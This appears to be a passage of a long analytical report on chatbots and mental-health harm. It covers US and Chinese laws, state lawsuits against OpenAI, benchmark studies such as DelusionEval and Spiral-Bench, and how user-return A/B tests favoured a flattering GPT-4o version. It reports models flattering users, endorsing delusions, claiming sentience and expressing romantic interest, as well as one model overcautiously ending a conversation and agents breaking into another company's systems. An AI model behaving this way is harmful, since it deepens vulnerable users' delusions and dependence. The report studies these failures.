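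An earlier version of the bill would have made it easier to tell whether the law works. According to a California Legislature analysis, it required regular independent audits and a yearly count of the times a chatbot itself brought up suicide. The final law has neither. From July 2027, operators must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. That number could rise because more users were in distress, detection improved or the product grew, so it cannot be used to work out how often chatbots still answer badly.

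After Kentucky sued Character.AI, a company spokesperson told reporters that removing open-ended chat for under-18s went "much further than the law requires" (WKMS's *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026)). This was true of California's law, which lets minors chat for as long as they like, so that law cannot have forced the change. It may still have encouraged the change, because the governor had signed the bill 16 days before the company announced its limit. The spokesperson said the limit covered users under 18 "in the U.S.", which is also where the company faced the lawsuits.

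New York's law resembles California's but leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general. Legislators elsewhere soon followed, and Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny* lists similar bills in seven more states, including Florida, Pennsylvania and Washington. But a commentary from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) argues that US federal policy has left companion chatbots to the market, and that the European Union's bans on certain AI practices focus on workplaces and schools and miss the private settings where people form relationships with chatbots.

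China's rules may have had a more direct effect. Its internet regulator's December 2025 draft called for a human employee to take over when a user said they intended to kill themselves, which is far more than California requires. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents ahead of the rules. If the rules were the reason, this is the clearest case in the table of a law changing a product. Disabling these agents reduces people's exposure to one kind of chatbot, but doesn't show how the companies' remaining chatbots treat a user in distress.

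### Letters and inquiries

State attorneys general enforce consumer-protection law, and their letters are usually warnings that they may sue. The first letter followed the Reuters report on Meta's internal guidelines, and *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States* lists its 12 recipients, including OpenAI, xAI and the makers of Replika and Chai. Meta announced its new training and limits for teenagers within days, but the Reuters report had already embarrassed the company, so the letter's effect is unknown.

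The second letter, in December 2025, went further by covering adults and the content of ordinary conversations. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that 42 attorneys general blamed companies for not doing enough about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs and cited at least six deaths. They warned that such outputs might break consumer-protection and children's privacy laws. The letter came seven months after OpenAI acknowledged that a flattering chatbot could raise mental health concerns. It made it harder for the companies to claim later that they had not known of the problem, though it created no new duty.

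The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, had opened its inquiry in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to minors. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry and compel answers without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so Mondaq is a little generous in describing the inquiry as part of a federal push for enforcement. The FTC can't use this power to order a company to change its product, but the answers could still be valuable because the companies hold most of the data on how often chatbot conversations go wrong.

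At the same time, the federal government was trying to restrain the states. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of 50 state standards, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. The states kept suing, including several led by his own party.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, alleges that the company and Altman ignored internal and external warnings and put speed and profit ahead of safety. It also alleges that ChatGPT causes behavioural addiction and encourages self-harm. State prosecutors had already opened a criminal investigation after reading the conversations between ChatGPT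 and the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI says that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime".

Procedure took up the first months of the case. It moved to federal court, and in September a judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that would apply before any trial. The injunction would bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, claiming it has human attributes that it lacks, or letting it prolong conversations to keep users engaged (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). The company would also have to stop developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval.

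The ban on prolonging conversations is closest to the behaviour at issue in the chatbot cases. The demand about new models is much broader, and Florida supports it partly by citing OpenAI's recent trouble with AI agents that broke into another company's systems. OpenAI replied that it had paused training of its most capable models and that governments should help set safety standards. This reply addresses the worry about agents but does little for someone who depends on ChatGPT emotionally. News coverage in late October still mentioned no ruling on the injunction.

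The eight states that sued on 14 October also want courts to change how ChatGPT treats young users, impose penalties, and make OpenAI give up the profits it made from young people who were harmed. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that no court has established the allegations.

These suits may already be partly out of date. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*, an Associated Press report, says all the incidents in them may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced its version of ChatGPT for teenagers. OpenAI released it two months after Florida sued, which is some evidence that pressure works. But Common Sense Media rated it poorly in October, so pressure may have produced a new product faster than safer behaviour.

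The best precedent for what such suits can achieve is the $18 billion settlement Meta agreed to in August 2026. It ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state, though Florida and New Mexico rejected it. Meta also agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. The settlement came almost five years after Meta's internal research on harm to teenagers leaked in September 2021. If the chatbot cases took as long, counting from Garcia's suit, a comparable settlement would come in the second half of 2029. That is well beyond the one to three years expected on the hopeful view, although companies may make changes along the way.

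OpenAI is also still arguing that ChatGPT is not a product. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that in October 2026 the company asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the Florida State shooting, partly on that ground. If courts agree, one of the main forces meant to correct chatbots will be weaker.

### Whether correction after deaths counts as reliable

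The most serious objection, moral as well as practical, is that a system that acts only once people have died has already failed them. Just after parents testified to the US Senate about their children, Dignum, Ericson and Tucker (2025) wrote in *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation* that the harms were "never inevitable", and blamed lax regulation and a culture of irresponsibility in the technology industry. If they are right that the harms were predictable, the industry could have learned about them without waiting for victims. The Belgian death of March 2023 supports them, since it gave the industry a public warning 11 months before Sewell Setzer died.

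Defenders of gradual correction can reply that no safety system prevents every first harm. Cars, medicines and aircraft all killed people before adequate safety rules existed. On this view, a system is reliable as long as harm doesn't keep growing after everyone knows about it.

This is a sensible standard, but whether chatbots meet it depends on how fast their use grows. ChatGPT grew from 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025 to about 800 million by early 2026, so the rate of harm per user had to fall by 37.5 percent to keep the number of people affected from rising. GPT-5 probably reduced some harmful behaviours by more than that, but nobody has published a count of the harm itself.

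Growth also widens the gap in harm between a long delay and a short one. Suppose the number of people harmed each month doubles every year until a correction stops the harm. The total harm over a delay of $L$ years is proportional to $2^L - 1$, so a three-year delay does seven times as much harm as a one-year delay. If the number harmed each month stayed constant, it would do three times as much. A delay of one to three years may be tolerable for Character.AI, whose audience had roughly stopped growing, but far too long for a product whose audience doubles every year.

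The standard is also rather low. A chatbot linked to the same number of deaths every year would pass it, but nobody would accept that from an airline. A better standard would also include whether one company's failure makes the next company's product safer. Meta acted faster than Character.AI had, but xAI launched its flirtatious companion nine months after Garcia sued.

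## Whether the harmful behaviour has diminished

If the inability argument is right and developers cannot remove a harmful behaviour, newer models should show it about as often as older ones, or show it in places that tests miss. Researchers have tested both possibilities and found that OpenAI's newer models feed delusions much less often than GPT-4o did, though the size of the drop depends heavily on how the test works. Some other companies' recent models still endorse a user's delusion in most of their replies to the same conversations.

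### Replaying real conversations

Most tests of how chatbots treat deluded users have relied on invented users. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead used the chat logs of 18 real people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them. The researchers reached some of them through Allan Brooks, who is suing OpenAI over his own delusion. GPT-4o wrote almost 90% of the chatbot messages in these logs.

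The researchers divided the logs into stretches of up to 20 messages and kept 589 that clearly showed at least one of 16 behaviours. Fourteen of the behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or professing love for the user, are linked to harm. The other two, discouraging self-harm and discouraging violence, are protective.

For each message the user had sent, the researchers gave the model under test the real conversation up to that point and recorded its reply. They scored the reply and discarded it, so the next prompt contained only the original chatbot's replies. Every model therefore faced the same conversations, but nobody can tell whether a better model would have taken the conversation in a different direction. By the tenth message, a model that would have calmed the user down is reading nine replies from one that did not. This makes the test hard, but the same situation can happen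 in real life. When OpenAI moved everyone to GPT-5 in August 2025, anyone who continued an old conversation put the new model in much the same position.

Another language model, GPT-5.1, scored each reply from 0 to 10 for the behaviour in question, and a cut-off turned the score into a yes or no. Moore and colleagues put the judge's accuracy at 77.9 percent, measured against the majority view of human raters, but their appendix gives that figure for a Gemini model and 79.8 percent for GPT-5.1. By either figure, the judge disagrees with the human majority on about one reply in five.

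The judge's errors are less of a problem for comparing models than they sound. The researchers chose the cut-offs to avoid false alarms, so most of the errors are probably missed cases, and the true rates are probably higher than reported. False alarms would make a fall look smaller than it was, because they add more to a low rate than to a high one. A bigger worry is that the judge might be lenient towards models from its own company. OpenAI made GPT-5.1 and, like Google, helped to fund the study.

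### How large the fall was

One group of four behaviours, which the researchers call "delusional", consists of endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient, claiming abilities the chatbot lacks, and dwelling on metaphysical themes. In the original transcripts, these behaviours appeared at a rate of 86.2 percent. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, the rate was 50.3 percent. For GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, it was 15.6 percent. The fall can be worked out from either starting point:

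$$\frac{86.2 - 15.6}{86.2} \approx 82\% \qquad\qquad \frac{50.3 - 15.6}{50.3} \approx 69\%$$

The 69 percent figure is fairer because the researchers chose these stretches for their bad behaviour. Suppose GPT-4o would encourage a certain delusion in half of its replies to a message. If researchers keep only the occasions when it did so, the rate will be close to 100 percent. If they then ask the same model again, the rate will drop to about 50 percent, although the model hasn't improved. Comparing GPT-5.4 with the original transcripts would make this drop look like progress. Running both models again on the same conversations avoids this error.

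However, the researchers reran a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predated the two flattering updates of spring 2025. It also lacked ChatGPT's system prompt and its memory of earlier conversations. Some of the gap between 86.2 and 50.3 percent may therefore reflect a real difference between that version and the one people were using when they came to harm. If so, the fall since spring 2025 was larger than 69 percent.

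The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 is 34.7 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 27.7 to 41.6). It stays above 33 points whichever participant the researchers leave out, so the result does not depend on any single participant. But the 18 participants came forward about their experiences, so they are not a random sample of users, or even of harmed users.

The behaviour closest to delusion reinforcement fell much more steeply. GPT-4o endorsed the user's delusion in 36.7 percent of replies, and GPT-5.4 did so in 1.2 percent. About two-thirds of the remaining behaviour in the wider group for GPT-5.4 is talk on metaphysical themes, which appeared in 41.1 percent of its replies to the conversations chosen for it. Such talk is harmless for many people but could be dangerous for someone who believes a machine is revealing the secrets of the universe to him.

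Some of this progress only reversed an increase in harmful behaviour that came with GPT-4o. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 Turbo, from April 2024, had a rate of 32.3 percent on the delusional group, well below GPT-4o's. From GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, the rate fell by about half. Sycophancy has barely improved over the same span, with both models scoring about 21 percent. GPT-5.4 is much less likely than GPT-4o to tell users that their ideas are of historic importance (6.7 percent against 45.1), but it still praises and affirms them about as often as GPT-4 Turbo did.

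ChatGPT had about 1.6 times as many weekly users in early 2026 as in the spring of 2025. If people at risk made up the same share of users throughout, and the test reflects what they saw, a 69 percent fall in the rate of such replies would still have roughly halved the total number (1.6 × 0.31 ≈ 0.5).

### Long conversations

The 20-message stretches that Moore and colleagues scored are short compared with the conversations in the lawsuits, so they also gave GPT-5.4 more of the conversation that came before each stretch. The model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0 percent of its replies to people who had expressed suicidal thoughts when it had no added history, and in 41.1 percent when it had 350 earlier messages.

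Failing to discourage self-harm is different from encouraging it, and GPT-5.4 never encouraged it in the main test. Some of the failures may be harmless, because a chatbot that has just urged someone to call a crisis line need not repeat the advice in its next reply. But the rise in failures is a bad sign, since the people most at risk tend to have the longest conversations. Going by the lawsuit Bowen Wan's parents filed, 350 messages would have been about one day's use for her.

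The evidence for this rise is fairly weak. The self-harm test used only 40 stretches of conversation from six people. The researchers could test each length only on conversations that were at least that long, so the rise could partly reflect differences in which conversations were included.

Their broader analysis makes it more likely that conversation length has a real effect. For every 100 messages added, the rate of delusional behaviours rose by about 4 percentage points and the rate of declared affection or special connection rose by about 6, while discouragement of harm fell by about 4. These figures allow for how often the earlier chatbot replies had shown the same behaviour, so GPT-5.4 was doing more than copying those replies.

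This partly supports Steven Adler's warning that a developer might teach a model to avoid flattery only where it is obvious. A model whose safeguards weaken over hundreds of messages has learned something less general than OpenAI wanted. But the researchers tested only GPT-5.4 with long histories. GPT-4o may have got worse even faster, which would mean OpenAI has made progress on this problem too. Even with 350 added messages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 41.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.0 percent for GPT-4o with none.

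OpenAI sounded more reassuring in October 2025, when it estimated that its latest models stayed over 95 percent reliable in long, difficult conversations. The results it showed were for conversations in which someone asks for instructions for self-harm or suicide. A model can refuse every such request and still do little to talk the person out of the idea, so OpenAI's estimate and the DelusionEval result could both be right.

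### Tests inside ChatGPT

Moore and colleagues tested the models through the API, so their results may differ from what people see in ChatGPT.

The most widely used simulated test, Spiral-Bench, also runs through the API. The researcher Sam Paech built it in the summer of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*. A language model called Kimi K2 plays a trusting, easily influenced "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each, and GPT-5 grades the tested model's replies. The Decoder reports that in the first results, GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, scored over 86 points for safety, while a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 22.4.

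In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues at Princeton University used 14 of Paech's opening prompts to test GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in ChatGPT and through the API. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each. For the ChatGPT conversations, research assistants copied in each message from the simulated user by hand. Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours and four helpful ones, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

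In the chat product, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, after weighting for strength. In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o told the user he was not imagining a conspiracy and offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampered vials. GPT-5 was still sycophantic almost once per turn and flattered the user more often than it pushed back. It also carried on chatting as if nothing were unusual when the simulated user claimed to be in an ambulance and then at the hospital.

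GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often, but at different times. GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and less as the conversation went on. GPT-5 rarely did so at first but did so increasingly often, which is better for someone whose condition is worsening. GPT-5 therefore improved over 20 turns in this respect, although GPT-5.4 later got worse in others over hundreds of messages. Twenty turns may be too few for such a decline to show.

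The graders agreed only moderately with each other, and there were only 14 conversations for each combination of model and connection. But the main results were the same with each human grader's scores and with GPT-5's. This makes it less likely that the improvement in DelusionEval comes from an OpenAI judge favouring OpenAI's models.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat product, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less there than in chat. On these numbers, harmful behaviour would have fallen by about two-thirds from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in the chat product, but by over 80 percent through the API. DelusionEval's 69 percent may therefore overstate the improvement that users saw, though the older version of GPT-4o in that test has the opposite effect.

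The gap may have arisen partly because ChatGPT sometimes used another model when users had selected GPT-4o. By October 2025 OpenAI was moving sensitive conversations to safer models. This could help explain why GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often in the chat product as through the API in the Princeton tests. If so, subscribers who had gone back to GPT-4o had some protection that autumn, and the threefold difference understates how much better GPT-5 was than GPT-4o itself.

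### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI's figures at GPT-5's release amount to a fall of roughly 60 percent in sycophantic replies. That autumn, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an update had led to 65 to 80 percent fewer answers that fell short of the company's standards. This reduction is relative to the August 2025 version of GPT-5, so it is in addition to any improvement GPT-5 had already made over GPT-4o. For a separate comparison with GPT-4o, OpenAI had clinicians rate more than 1,800 answers.

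| Type of conversation | Acceptable answers in OpenAI's automated test, August to October 2025 | Fall in bad answers in real use, August to October 2025 | Fall in bad answers compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% to 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | About 80% | 42% |

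The automated test's results look the most impressive but are probably the least reliable measure of progress. For psychosis and mania, bad answers fell by 89 percent, from 73 to 8 percent. But OpenAI picked the examples because they were likely to draw bad answers. If it chose them partly by looking at where its existing models failed, that selection lowered the old model's score, just as selection made the original transcripts in DelusionEval look so bad. OpenAI also trained the new model towards the same written standards that the automated grader applied.

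The figures for real use avoid that problem and matter more to the public. But OpenAI gave only the percentage reduction, not the rates before and after. A 65 percent reduction could leave one bad answer in ten such conversations or one in a thousand.

The clinicians' ratings give the most cautious estimate of the three measures. The clinicians found 39 to 52 percent fewer bad answers than from GPT-4o, on conversations that OpenAI had chosen to be difficult. They agreed with each other about what counts as a good answer only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Random disagreement tends to shrink the measured difference between two models, so the real improvement may be somewhat larger.

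OpenAI's figures also suggest that the main correction came after GPT-5's release. In an addendum to GPT-5's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), OpenAI compared the default model of 15 August with the one it launched on 3 October. The August model gave an acceptable answer in only 27 percent of the difficult conversations about psychosis and similar conditions. It was already much better with people who expressed an intention to harm themselves, scoring 0.874 out of 1, compared with 0.933 for the October model. Self-harm was also the area where OpenAI had worked the longest.

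The Princeton audit also suggests that harmful behaviour diminished. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from early October with Paech's from mid-August, using the same prompts. In August GPT-5 had shown about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. By October this had reversed, although the researchers used the same model name and connection. The update of 3 October is the most likely explanation. GPT-5's good score in Spiral-Bench's first results does not necessarily conflict with the poor August result, because OpenAI offered several models under the name GPT-5 and the good score may belong to a different one.

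GPT-5 may therefore have been only a modest improvement for deluded users until the October 2025 update. If so, the correction lag for delusions was about five months from OpenAI's May 2025 post, rather than the three months between that post and GPT-5's release in August. The update also came more than a month after the Raine family sued.

Kirgis and colleagues are right that outside safety tests soon go out of date, since a company can change its product the next day. But they go too far in concluding from the reversal that such tests are of little use, because that change was for the better and OpenAI announced it. If a later update made ChatGPT worse, though, the public might learn of it only from new tests or new victims.

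### How the developers compare

Not every AI company has made the progress OpenAI has. The table gives the percentage of replies in DelusionEval that showed each of four behaviours. Higher numbers are worse in the first three columns and better in the last.

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Claims to be sentient | Expresses romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 18.5 | 18.1 | 35.2 | 16.6 |
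| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 11.9 | 24.2 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 47.7 | 48.9 | 53.7 | 20.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 61.9 | 57.1 | 51.2 | 33.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 59.8 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
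| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |

Moore and colleagues advise against comparing companies' progress over time, because their models came out on different dates. But GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 both date from March 2026, and Grok endorsed the user's delusion about 50 times as often as GPT-5.4 did. Even if the judge somewhat favoured OpenAI's model, that could hardly explain the gap.

Newer or larger models were not always safer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro endorsed delusions about half as often as the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed romantic interest about three times as often as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and much less capable model. Safety in these conversations doesn't seem to improve automatically as models become more capable, so companies probably have to work on it directly.

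A low rate of bad behaviour can also be misleading, because a chatbot that avoids flattering people can still fail to respond to signs that they are in danger. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was the least sycophantic model tested and endorsed delusions in only 9.0 percent of replies, but it discouraged self-harm in just 5.7 percent.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether chatbots notice that a user may be ill. In November and December 2025, the researchers sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month, from an invented man who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep. He begins by asking whether companies track his data and gradually slides towards psychosis, with AI becoming part of his delusion. Four trained psychology students rated each reply on a four-point scale, from naive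 engagement with his ideas to steady recognition that he might be ill.

The models differed widely in how soon they raised the possibility of a mental health problem. The three Claude 4.5 models did so between day 3 and day 6. GPT-5.1 took 7 days in its faster version and 14 in the version that reasons before answering, while GPT-4o took 22. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Anthropic had clearly changed something important between Claude Sonnet 4, which did not raise the possibility in 30 days, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which raised it on day 6.

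Neither version of GPT-5.1 ever advised the man to take a break from the chatbot, even after recognising that he was probably ill. The Claude 4.5 models gave this advice on 23 to 28 of the 30 days. Both GPT-5.1 versions also kept presenting themselves as his helper, which is worrying when a person's delusion involves AI and could also deepen emotional dependence.

Claude Haiku 4.5 may have been too cautious. On day 3, it told the man to stop talking to it, when he had said only that he had slept badly and kept thinking about being watched through his devices. Sterna and colleagues count this as a failure too, because the model gave this advice before it had done much to explain his symptoms or help him test his fears against reality. They add that people with early symptoms need reassurance and help building the motivation to get treatment.

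Each model had only one conversation in this study, so a few days' difference between two models could be chance. The script was also fixed, so the man kept getting worse whatever the chatbot told him, and the study is better at showing whether a model notices a decline than whether it could prevent one. As in DelusionEval, the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models handled deluded users better than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Anthropic's models did better than OpenAI's in this study, whereas GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions least in DelusionEval. The two studies tested different model versions with different questions, so neither company is clearly ahead.

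None of these researchers tested Character.AI or Replika, so the best measurements cover general chatbots. It is still unknown how often the harmful behaviour happens in companion apps, where the first deaths occurred.

### Models released since September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all the company's safety tests. It also reports significant gains in difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals what the user intends. Such conversations are closer to the cases in the lawsuits than tests with one alarming message are, because several of the people who died had revealed their state of mind gradually.

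OpenAI also reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six of OpenAI's tests for users under 18, including those on self-harm and emotional reliance. A month later, however, Common Sense Media gave ChatGPT for Teens a poor rating. The two results may not conflict. The teenagers' version could have been running an older model, and since OpenAI compared Astra only with its predecessor, Astra could have improved on every test and still fail too often.

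It is also hard to track OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to Astra. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because it keeps changing the tests, graders and policies. Some of these changes make sense. A test that every model passes is no longer informative, and the GPT-5.6 system card includes a newer kind of mental health test, in which simulated users try to draw out bad answers. But OpenAI could also keep running one old test on every new model. Without that, OpenAI can report that each release improves on the last, while nobody outside the company knows how much the harmful behaviour has decreased overall.

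### What is left of the inability argument

These results show that a developer can reduce how often its models reinforce delusions. On the same conversations, the rate of endorsing delusions fell from 36.7 percent for a November 2024 OpenAI model to 1.2 percent for one from March 2026. Moore and colleagues tested the models without ChatGPT's surrounding safeguards, so a filter or a few lines in the system prompt can't explain the drop. OpenAI had found a way to make the behaviour rare in short conversations with GPT-5.4, so xAI's failure to do the same with Grok 4.20 that month is hard to blame on the state of the science.

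Yudkowsky and Soares expected something like this fall in harmful behaviour, so it does not refute them, but it should make a deep cause somewhat less likely. One of the stronger tests of a real fix is whether the behaviour returns when a developer removes the system prompt and filters. GPT-5.4 largely passed that test in short conversations.

GPT-5.4 became more likely to slip into delusional behaviours as conversations grew longer. This is the best remaining evidence for the inability argument, because OpenAI had known about the weakness since at least August 2025, seven months before the model came out, and said that it was working on it. But an ordinary technical limit could also explain the weakness, without any hidden drive. Models may follow their training less closely when the prompt contains hundreds of messages unlike those they learned from. Researchers could tell the two explanations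 apart by training a model on very long conversations about one kind of delusion and checking whether it also improved on others.

Yudkowsky and Soares also predicted that when companies suppress one bad behaviour, another will appear. The evidence so far is weak. GPT-5.1's failure to advise the user to turn away from the chatbot was not new, since GPT-4o gave that advice on only one day out of 30. Claude Haiku 4.5 was too quick to end the conversation, which is a newer kind of failure, but it looks like the result of too much training towards the right behaviour.

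The remaining rates do support the more modest conclusion that, in the terms used for the other cases, the correction was partial. Nearly a year after OpenAI acknowledged the danger of a flattering chatbot, its model still failed to discourage self-harm in three out of ten replies to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts, and in about four out of ten late in a long conversation. The correction was large for delusions at OpenAI and smaller for flattery. At xAI, it is hard to see any correction by the spring of 2026.

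## Whether profit delayed the fixes

By March 2026 OpenAI's newest model was far less likely than GPT-4o to endorse a delusion, but it still flattered people about as much as GPT-4 Turbo had two years earlier. Profit could explain the difference. Few customers want a chatbot to confirm that strangers are following them, so a company loses little business by preventing that, but many people enjoy praise and may use a chatbot less without it.

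The popularity of flattery does not by itself show that profit delayed the fixes. There must also be evidence that this popularity influenced OpenAI's decisions and that the company had a remedy it would otherwise have used sooner.

### How HH won its trials

In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, with help from an audience measurement company it later bought. Hill and Valentino-DeVries quote Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying this was controversial because colleagues who cared about impressive demonstrations did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

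For that month's update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. HH, the version that OpenAI later withdrew because it flattered users, did best. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

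The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and said it felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised the user extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released HH anyway. Staff later traced the flattery to training that had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

In its post of 2 May 2025, OpenAI agrees with most of this but describes a vaguer warning. It says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Employees may have remembered a vague worry as a clear one after it proved right, or the company may have played down a clear warning. In both accounts, OpenAI trusted its measurements over its own experts, a decision it has since called wrong.

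Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on how developers train AI models, blames a simple error in training and testing for the flattery by OpenAI's model. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) rejects the suspicion that OpenAI flattered people on purpose, which he says many respected people in AI believed. Developers check a new model on perhaps hundreds of measures. HH scored well on nearly all of them, and engineers tend to trust scores over their own impressions. People who train chatbots' behaviour at the leading companies told him they were not thinking at all about keeping users hooked.

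He may well be right about those people, but the trials could still have favoured flattery. If a company builds many versions of a model and releases the one that users return to most, a flattering version can win without anyone designing it to flatter. The company can stop this by changing how it chooses. In its May post, OpenAI promised to do this by blocking a release on its experts' judgement even when the A/B tests look good.

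Profit in the narrow sense also explains less than it seems to. A subscriber pays the same fee for ten messages or ten thousand, and Lambert points out that longer use raises OpenAI's costs. The people at greatest risk may therefore have been among its least profitable subscribers. In research that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which included a month-long study of 981 people, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. (Unhappy people may also use it more.)

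OpenAI's need for growth is a better explanation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the company needed ever more users to justify its $500 billion valuation. A chatbot that people return to every day helps it grow, even if some of those users cost more than they pay. By late 2025 OpenAI was planning to sell advertising, which would tie its income more closely to the time people spend with the chatbot.

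### Three days for HH, 101 for GG

HH was ChatGPT's default for about three days. OpenAI then restored GG, the March version, which remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it 101 days later.

If OpenAI had simply followed return rates, it would have kept HH. It withdrew HH because its most vocal users hated the flattery and complained in public, which threatened the product's reputation. GG's milder flattery caused no such revolt, and the people it may have harmed were mostly not complaining. This is roughly what the profit explanation predicts, because a company has a commercial reason to hurry only when a fault annoys its customers. But the two versions differed in other ways too:

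| | HH | GG |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Praised plainly absurd ideas | Milder, though Altman also called it too sycophantic |
| Visibility | Users complained right away | Reports of delusions emerged over weeks, from private conversations |
| Ease of reversal | An earlier version was ready | Going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding |

The most serious rival explanation is that HH was easier to reverse, because OpenAI already had a fix for HH but none for GG that kept those gains, though it might have been able to build one. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in ziyunli's notes, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI trained GPT-4o largely on which of two answers people preferred, using comparisons that ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on this training did not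 get much better at science or reasoning. GG's flattery and its technical gains may therefore have had different causes, in which case OpenAI could have retrained the model to keep the gains without the flattery.

Retraining takes time, however. OpenAI had been updating GPT-4o roughly every ten weeks, and GG stayed in place for just over fourteen. By this rough estimate, the normal schedule explains most of the delay, and a lack of urgency explains perhaps a month of it. But a company that regarded GG as dangerous could have worked faster than usual.

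The return of GPT-4o for paying subscribers in August 2025 is a clearer test, because no technical obstacle was involved. Customer pressure clearly drove that decision, but the money at stake turned out to be small. Shortly before GPT-4o was retired, 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimates was about 100,000 people. At the standard price of $20 a month, they would have paid about $2 million monthly, and not all of them would have cancelled if the model had been removed. OpenAI could not have known in August how few would keep using it, and it probably feared a wider backlash. That fear could explain the first few weeks, but it is a poor reason for keeping the model for six months.

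Fortune also reports that these users disliked GPT-5.2, the newest model at the time, partly because of the guardrails OpenAI had added to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kind of relationship they had with GPT-4o. Improving the model's quality could not have won them over completely while those guardrails remained.

### Code Orange

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all OpenAI employees. According to four employees quoted by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen" and that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo listing goals, including raising the number of daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. This is the most direct evidence that OpenAI thought a safer model was costing it business.

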